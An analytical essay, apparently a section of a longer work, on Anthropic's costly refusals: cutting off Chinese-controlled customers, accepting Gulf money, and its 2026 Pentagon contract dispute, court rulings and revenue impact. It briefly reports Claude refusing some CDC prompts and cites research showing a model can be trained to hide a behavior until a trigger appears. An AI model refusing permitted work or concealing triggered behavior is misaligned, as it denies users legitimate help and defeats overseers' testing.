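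Anthropic could also hope for goodwill in Washington, where it was already on bad terms with the Trump administration, because few policies had as much support in both parties as keeping American technology from the Chinese military. Anthropic announced the China rule and gave a newspaper an estimate of its cost, but did neither when it refused police contractors that same month.

If Anthropic adopted its rule against Chinese-controlled companies to gain goodwill, it gained little. The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk soon after Amodei cited the forgone revenue. In its S-1, Anthropic warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. But Anthropic could not have known this would happen when it adopted the rule.

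Anthropic's lost profit, c in the earlier inequality, was probably $50 million to $150 million a year when it announced the rule, and could have been close to zero while capacity was short. The benefits, B, included protection from copying, lower legal risk and the hope of better relations with the government. A company that cared nothing about the Chinese military might well have decided that the rule was worth adopting.

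OpenAI's behavior is the best evidence against that reading. OpenAI also had valuable models to protect and a government to please, but Trae kept access to its models, so OpenAI evidently did not think an ownership test was worth the lost sales. Google is a poorer comparison because Chinese exporters buy a lot of its advertising, so it had more to lose by offending them. However, Anthropic may have expected a larger B than OpenAI did, because it had worse relations with the administration to repair. The rule is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to keep Claude from companies under Chinese control, and much better evidence than a location block would have been.

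### Money from the Gulf

About six weeks before the China rule, WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Both are monarchies whose rulers face no competitive elections. In 2024, Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on September 2, 2025, two days before it cut off Chinese-controlled customers, citing democratic interests.

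Amodei acknowledged in the memo that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and he wasn't happy about it. But he thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that investors in the region had $100 billion or more available, and wrote that without their money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading developers. He still opposed building large AI data centers in the Gulf, since authoritarian governments could use control of the hardware to gain military power or pressure democracies. He thought a purely financial stake gave them no such control. He conceded that the hope of further investment could give the Gulf states some influence over the company, and predicted that critics would accuse it of hypocrisy.

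Part of that accusation fails because a company can consistently accept an autocrat's money and refuse to give him its technology. Anthropic said it objected to Chinese-controlled customers because they could use Claude for military purposes or copy it, and owning a minority stake does not by itself let an investor do either.

However, the Emirates and Qatar are on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi can pass the ownership test and buy Claude. Gulf governments can pressure local companies much as China's can. The rule therefore follows the rivalry between the United States and China more closely than the difference between democracies and autocracies. The policy is defensible, because China has far greater military and AI capabilities than the Gulf states, but Anthropic's announcement described a broader principle than the one the company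 applies.

The two decisions also involved very different sums. Anthropic gave up a few percent of its revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled customers, but it might have lost billions of dollars in investment by refusing Gulf money. In hindsight, it needed that money less than Amodei feared. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, though nobody could have counted on raising that much in July 2025. The decision to accept Gulf money suggests a limit on how much Anthropic would give up to avoid enriching autocrats. It is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic would give up to keep Claude from the Chinese military, which is a different harm.

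### When refusing becomes a legal duty

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic turned down a Chinese request for access to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had released it only to selected organizations. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes the New York Times report that broke the story. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access at a private meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The meeting was an unofficial dialogue of the kind that often prepares for formal talks, and US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The request alarmed the White House's National Security Council.

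Anthropic refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. China seems to have cared about the answer, since by August its officials were privately anxious that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon, according to Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*. But the refusal reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's values. The request came with no reported offer of payment, and Anthropic was also keeping the model from nearly all of its American customers. Agreeing would also have been a political disaster for Anthropic in Washington.

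The US government soon forced Anthropic to refuse many more customers. On June 12, 2026, it ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. It believed the government had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports other reasons, including a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concern about unauthorized Chinese access. If that concern did influence the order, evasion of Anthropic's rules helped cost the company sales to all its other customers.

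Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. While the order was in force, the law barred Anthropic from selling these models to a Chinese-controlled company, so its refusal to do so is not evidence of its principles.

The earlier inequality can include legal penalties. Let L be the penalty a company expects if it makes an illegal sale, so that an uncommitted company refuses whenever B + L is greater than c. Suppose refusing a group of customers costs c = $150 million in profit and brings in B = $50 million. If the sales are legal, the uncommitted company sells. If the government bans them and the company sees a 10% chance of a $2 billion penalty, L is $200 million. B + L is then $250 million, which is greater than c,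 so even the uncommitted company refuses.

The prospect of a law can weaken the signal, because a company that expects a ban in a year gives up only one year of sales by acting early, and gets credit for acting voluntarily. Anthropic warns about future US rules in its S-1, which suggests that it takes this possibility seriously. But no such ban was imminent in September 2025, so Anthropic probably expected to keep losing these sales for years.

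According to Zhou, the S-1 also warns that China may respond with measures that limit access to American models or reduce demand for them. If Beijing barred Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from using Claude, they would stop trying to buy it, and Anthropic could keep its ownership rule without losing any sales.

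## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic would not serve Chinese-controlled companies, but it wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. In early 2026 it offered to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause with no exceptions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every company that does business with the military. One court has since ruled for Anthropic, and another, applying a different law, ruled for the government.

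### What Anthropic already allowed

In June 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions to its usage policy to let selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. It still prohibited weapons design and malicious cyber operations. That November it agreed to supply Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, the company that took over the work after Google left Maven. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

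By January 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its terms further, according to facts Judge Rita Lin treated as undisputed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Military users could analyze foreign intelligence, conduct some kinds of intelligence collection and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

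The Pentagon worked with Anthropic under those two restrictions for about two years. During that time it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. So in the dispute that followed, the Pentagon was the one asking for new terms.

### The demand and the deadline

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. During those talks, officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Lin does not list which ones, but by February the company said it supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions, so it had evidently dropped the rest.

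From December 4, Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. On January 9, Hegseth made a compromise harder by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but the public argument was sharper. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

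Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

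On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. They are less contradictory than he suggested, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about its supplier's conditions. But it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to supply software, and Lin later took the second threat as evidence that Hegseth did not really suspect sabotage.

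Anthropic knew when it refused that the Pentagon might retaliate, so c in the earlier inequality already included the expected retaliation. But it may have discounted the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the next day, called a designation "legally unsound" and promised to fight it in court.

### Why it kept two restrictions

Anthropic's two restrictions might seem unnecessary, because the "any lawful use" clause arguably already excluded mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that mass surveillance is unlawful, and that autonomous weapons would currently do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law.

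On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. His example was the personal data that agencies can buy without a warrant, and critics later found the same gap in OpenAI's contract. He also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The law is an even weaker limit on autonomous weapons, because the main American rule requiring human control is a Pentagon directive that Hegseth can rewrite at will, as Lawfare notes. Under the "any lawful use" clause, the military's permitted uses of Claude would change whenever Congress changed the law or the Pentagon changed its rules. Anthropic wanted two limits that would stay the same whatever the government's lawyers concluded.

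Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower and may not last. Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, were vital to defending democracy, and that even fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical. He objected that current models were not reliable enough and that proper oversight did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. If Anthropic decides that its models are good enough, it can drop this restriction without contradicting anything it said in 2026. Dropping the surveillance restriction without contradicting itself would be harder, because Anthropic defends that restriction as a matter of fundamental rights.

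### A limit that existed only in the contract

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what military users type into it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block a request. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and may decline to install.

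If an agency fed Claude the phone records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably find out only through a leak, much as Microsoft learned from the Guardian what Unit 8200 was storing. Anthropic could then sue for breach of contract or stop supplying new models. OpenAI says it kept more technical control under its own classified agreement by running the filters itself.

A contractual ban still has some value because most officers and contractors follow the terms they have agreed to, and an employee who sees a violation can cite a written rule. But Anthropic's lack of access weakened both sides' arguments. The Pentagon had little reason to fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle, and Anthropic was risking its largest government customer for a promise it could not monitor.

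### The government's case

The best argument for the clause is that elected officials, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to fund a program, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His brief was the only one that an outside group filed in support of the government in the appeals court.

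Vague limits can also be dangerous in a crisis. If attackers are closing on a base too fast for people to pick out each target, the commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier would call the base's automated defenses "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic was presumably trying to be flexible by offering exceptions, but a commander could reasonably see the call as asking for permission.

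Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

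The security argument doesn't depend on a hidden off switch, because Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and won't do, nobody can fully inspect the result, and the military has to keep installing new versions or fall behind. A company with strong moral views could train them into the next model without telling the customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody suggested malice, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could get people killed. Tests might not catch such a refusal in advance, because Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to hide a behavior until it encounters a particular trigger.

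### Anthropic's reply

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. In his view, the company was only choosing what to sell. It had disclosed its two restrictions before the Pentagon bought anything, and the Pentagon could buy from somebody else. Anthropic also said the restrictions had not, to its knowledge, affected any government mission.

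Whether a vendor's refusal amounts to a veto depends on the buyer's alternatives. Hegseth said he had many. xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model with no restrictions, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI announced a classified agreement within a day. But Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer on the military's classified networks, and Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace it. Until a replacement was ready, Anthropic's conditions restricted the military more than an ordinary vendor's would have.

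The accountability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Voters can usually see that a war is going on and judge the officials running it. They can't judge a secret program that monitors them, and it could help officials avoid accountability. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law against such programs, but Congress had not passed one.

Anthropic responded to the security concern by saying that the Pentagon tests every model and decides when to install it. The government offered Lin no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the risk of hidden behavior justifies excluding Anthropic, it also raises concerns about OpenAI and Google. The government's remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

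### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from selling computing power to Anthropic.

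Anthropic replied the same evening that Hegseth had no authority to do this, and that a designation could affect only Claude's use on Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the wider boycott.

On March 2, the next business day, Michael wrote a four-page memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received them on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

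Hegseth used two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one is a narrower law to protect military supply chains, and the other covers purchasing across the federal government. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts because Congress sends cases under the broader law directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
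|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law of 2011 | Federal procurement law of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2-1 on September 25, 2026 |

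### The ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude and said it could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. In her final ruling on August 27, she struck down the designation and found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process.

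Lin held that the statute reflected Congress's concern about covert acts, such as a supplier slipping malicious code into a system. But Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She wrote that an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

The district court also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters contained only a stock sentence that none were available. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. His reasons changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before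 or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier.

### The ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi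 Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May 19 hearing.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling, and Rao joined him. They read the broader law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies the government its use. They accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The lack of an off switch did not help the company, since it shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

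The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth had considered the company's response before he refused to change his mind on June 3. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage", so it should refer to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

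Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a supply chain law. Under the majority's reading, almost any software company that updates its product and limits its use could qualify as a risk. But the text gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in the later law where it had written "adversary" in the earlier one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

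### Punishment for refusing or for speaking out

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it had refused an essential contract term.

There is good evidence for both explanations. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied it to the contract term, which supports Katsas. But by then the press had covered the dispute for weeks, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the talks became public. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's public relations and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. His email of March 4 suggests that the Pentagon would still have signed a contract with the company it had just designated a risk. The refusal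 probably started the conflict, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

Other developers need to know which explanation is right. If refusing the clause was enough to provoke the designation, a company must include the risk of retaliation in c even when it refuses in private. If publicity was the main cause, a quiet refusal is safer, but outsiders won't see it or learn from it. Google's quiet exit from the drone contest that February brought no known punishment, but the comparison is imperfect because Google left a competition and did not ask the Pentagon to accept its terms.

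### Where the dispute stands

For now, Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order and protects contractors who use Claude for civilian work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The government had appealed Lin's March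 injunction, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic has announced no change to the two restrictions it refused to drop. The Usage Policy it published in 2026 still bans tracking people without their consent, but Anthropic can adapt that policy for government agencies by contract. The two restrictions were terms for military work, so Anthropic could change them without revising the public policy.

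## What the Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it kept its two restrictions. The Trump administration then tried to drive away its other customers. These losses need separate estimates, because if the Pentagon had let its agreement lapse and bought from somebody else, Anthropic would have lost only the sale it refused. Anthropic's executives expected the retaliation, which included the federal ban, the designation and the boycott, to cost many times more than that sale.

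### The refused sale

The best-known figure for the contract, $200 million, is the ceiling of the two-year agreement Anthropic signed in July 2025. The Pentagon would have had to order $100 million a year to reach it. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had committed only $2.0 million under OpenAI's matching agreement. Anthropic was probably selling more than that, since Claude was already on classified networks and in products defense contractors had built.

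Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the court a better estimate, which The Standard reports. He predicted that Anthropic would lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (income a company expects to repeat each year) from Defense Department contracts it already had or expected to win. Over the ten months from March to December 2026, the loss would be $125 million, or about 0.4% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year.

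Ramasamy also gave the court a much larger figure, the company's projection that its public-sector business would grow to multiple billions of dollars over the next five years. The run rate of that business had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. One month of rapid growth is a poor basis for a five-year forecast, especially with OpenAI, Google and xAI competing for the same contracts. But Google's sales team was right about the size of the Maven market, and Anthropic may have given up a similar position.

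### What Anthropic told the court

Anthropic filed sworn statements from its executives when it sued on March 9. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said customers could read the government's actions narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading barred them from using Claude in work for the Pentagon but allowed it for everything else. On the broad reading, they might lose their government contracts if they did any business with Anthropic.

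Rao's team estimated the losses under each reading, according to extracts in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Under the narrow reading, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. Under the broad reading, Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers who depended on the Pentagon. Rao said the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue "by multiple billions of dollars", after adjusting for how likely each customer was to take the broad reading.

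The extracts do not give the numbers behind that total, but the method is to multiply the revenue Anthropic expected from each group of customers by the chance that they take the broad reading and the share of their spending they would then cut. For example, if defense-dependent customers would have spent $3 billion in 2026, and there is a 70% chance that they take the broad reading and cut 75% of it, the expected loss is $1.6 billion. If other federal contractors would have spent $8 billion, and there is a 25% chance that they take the broad reading and cut 30%, that adds $600 million. The total is $2.2 billion, but it falls to $1.1 billion if both groups are half as likely to take the broad reading. Rao was estimating those chances within ten days of the ban, when nobody knew how customers would react.

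Customers had good reason to be confused. Rao complained that a Yahoo article had wrongly reported that Hegseth ordered contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Hegseth had written almost exactly that in his post, although he had no legal power to enforce it. A major investor also told Rao that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

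Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, described deals affected by the dispute. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic lost more than $100 million in sales it had expected to follow. The dispute also disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million. That figure probably includes $80 million of deals held up because the buyers wanted the right to cancel. Another customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon.

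Michael Mongan, a lawyer for Anthropic, gave the judge similar examples the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. He added that a pharmaceutical company had asked to shorten its contract by ten months.

These deals are the easiest part of the evidence to check, and together they come to about $300 million. That is well short of multiple billions, and only the $5 million cut and the partner's switch were definite losses. A customer who pauses a contract early in a crisis may still sign it later. But Smith could list only customers who told Anthropic what they were doing, so his statement would not include a company that quietly chose OpenAI.

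### How far to trust the forecast

Anthropic was asking for an emergency order, so it had to persuade the judge that it would suffer serious harm without one. That gave Rao a reason to give a high estimate, but he was under oath, which discouraged him from making one up. He used words like "could" and "at risk", so his statement would be true even if Anthropic lost much less than he estimated.

Four days earlier, Amodei had told the public in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers were unaffected by the designation. His claim and Rao's can both be true, because Amodei was explaining what the designation legally covered, while Rao was estimating what frightened customers might do. But Amodei had a reason to sound calmer, since he wanted to keep those customers, and Rao wanted the judge to worry that they would leave.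 The likely loss was therefore somewhere between what the two statements suggested.

The executives' figures also overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Ramasamy's $150 million is probably part of Rao's hundreds of millions, and the FDA sales may be part of the at least $500 million in recurring revenue that Anthropic expected from the public sector in 2026. Ramasamy said this public sector revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties.

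The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted some of this evidence in its August order. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that, before she intervened on March 26, defense contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and in many cases were looking to end it. She also cited the FDA switch, inquiries from more than a hundred worried enterprise customers, and similar concerns from investors. Trade associations for government contractors told her their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

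Lin recorded the forecast of multiple billions as something Anthropic "fears" would happen if the full designation and restrictions stood, not as a finding. She had no reason to calculate the loss, because she needed to know whether the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking out, and the government did not dispute that they would. No court has tested Rao's model.

### Revenue, fundraising and the share price

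Anthropic's sales grew rapidly after the ban. Its run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February. It passed $19 billion in early March, days after the designation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. It was above $30 billion in April and reached $47 billion in May.

Actual revenue also grew, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (the half-year total minus the second quarter) to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to the amended S-1 figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These quarterly figures are unaudited. The audited accounts run only to the end of 2025 and show a loss of $42 billion, including an accounting charge of $34 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina,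 2026). They cannot show the effect of the dispute, which began in 2026.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The Pentagon dispute probably did not cause the slowdown, because the worst of the uncertainty came in March. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts alone reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. It attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to short-term compute and a program that matches employees' donations.

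Rao's warning about investors proved wrong. He feared a spiral in which investors would avoid a company that was losing customers, and customers would avoid one that was struggling to raise money. By March, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion in total. That spring it raised $65 billion in a single round at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. It had been valued at $380 billion when the dispute began.

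Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Two days before trading began, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the final price was $83. The shares closed 17% above that on the first day, at just over $97, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

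The gain lasted less than a week. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $81.91 on November 24, about 1% below the offering price, after falling as low as $75.61 during the day. Neither the rise nor the fall measures the cost of the dispute, because investors had known about it for nine months when they bought the shares. A fair test would compare the price just before and just after Trump's post of February 27, but Anthropic was then private and had no daily share price.

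### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares must warn buyers about serious risks and can be sued for hiding them. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the president's order and the designation and warns that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases.

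The word "may" suggests that Anthropic knew of no material losses by October. US courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when the harm had already happened, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have insisted on disclosing any such losses. A loss is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. For a company with little profit, auditors often start from about 1% of revenue, which would be $332 million over nine months. Anthropic could therefore have lost a few hundred million dollars without having to report it. It may also have lost customers without knowing why they left.

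### Why a growing company can still have lost sales

Fast growth is weak evidence that the dispute cost Anthropic nothing, because we do not know how fast the company would have grown without it. If the dispute had reduced second-quarter revenue by 3%, Anthropic would have lost $357 million in three months, more than twice what Ramasamy expected it to lose from Pentagon contracts in a year. Yet its revenue would still have grown by 144%, and nobody could tell from the accounts that it would otherwise have grown by 152%.

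The growth had other causes too. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* attributes it mostly to business customers and names Claude Code as a major cause. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled between February and April, to over 1,000. Many of them were presumably buying a coding tool their engineers liked, and would have bought it without the Pentagon dispute.

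A shortage of computing capacity also reduced the damage. If a defense contractor left in July, Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to another customer or cut back on costly short-term compute, so it might lose little profit.

Rao's forecast of multiple billions also depended on the restrictions, most of which Lin's injunction suspended on March 26, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Worried companies could then show their lawyers a court order under which they could keep using Claude in civilian work. The order may have prevented most of the loss that Rao predicted, or that loss may not have happened even without the order. We can't tell which from later events, because most of the restrictions were no longer in force.

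The injunction gave Anthropic much less protection at the Pentagon, which could still change suppliers and enforce the second designation. The outcome was therefore close to the narrow reading, under which Rao had estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk.

### New users and new allies

The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a day, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Quartz cites. Claude downloads rose 51% over the same weekend, and the app reached the top of Apple's download chart. By April, Anthropic's paid consumer subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year.

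The 295% increase means that nearly four times as many people removed the ChatGPT app as on the previous day, but the usual number may be tiny compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. People who download Claude in protest may also never pay for it. Better evidence comes from an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers, which found a sharp rise in new Claude subscribers between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's public refusal in late February. Former users also returned in record numbers that month. But the analysis cannot separate people who admired Anthropic's position from people who had merely heard of Claude in the news.

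If each new subscriber pays $20 a month, Anthropic would need 625,000 additional subscribers for ten months to replace the $125 million it expected to lose from Pentagon contracts in 2026. That is plausible for a popular consumer app, but Anthropic has not said how many subscribers the publicity from the dispute brought in. Part of the gain also depended on OpenAI, whose users would have had no reason to switch in protest if it had refused the Pentagon's terms too.

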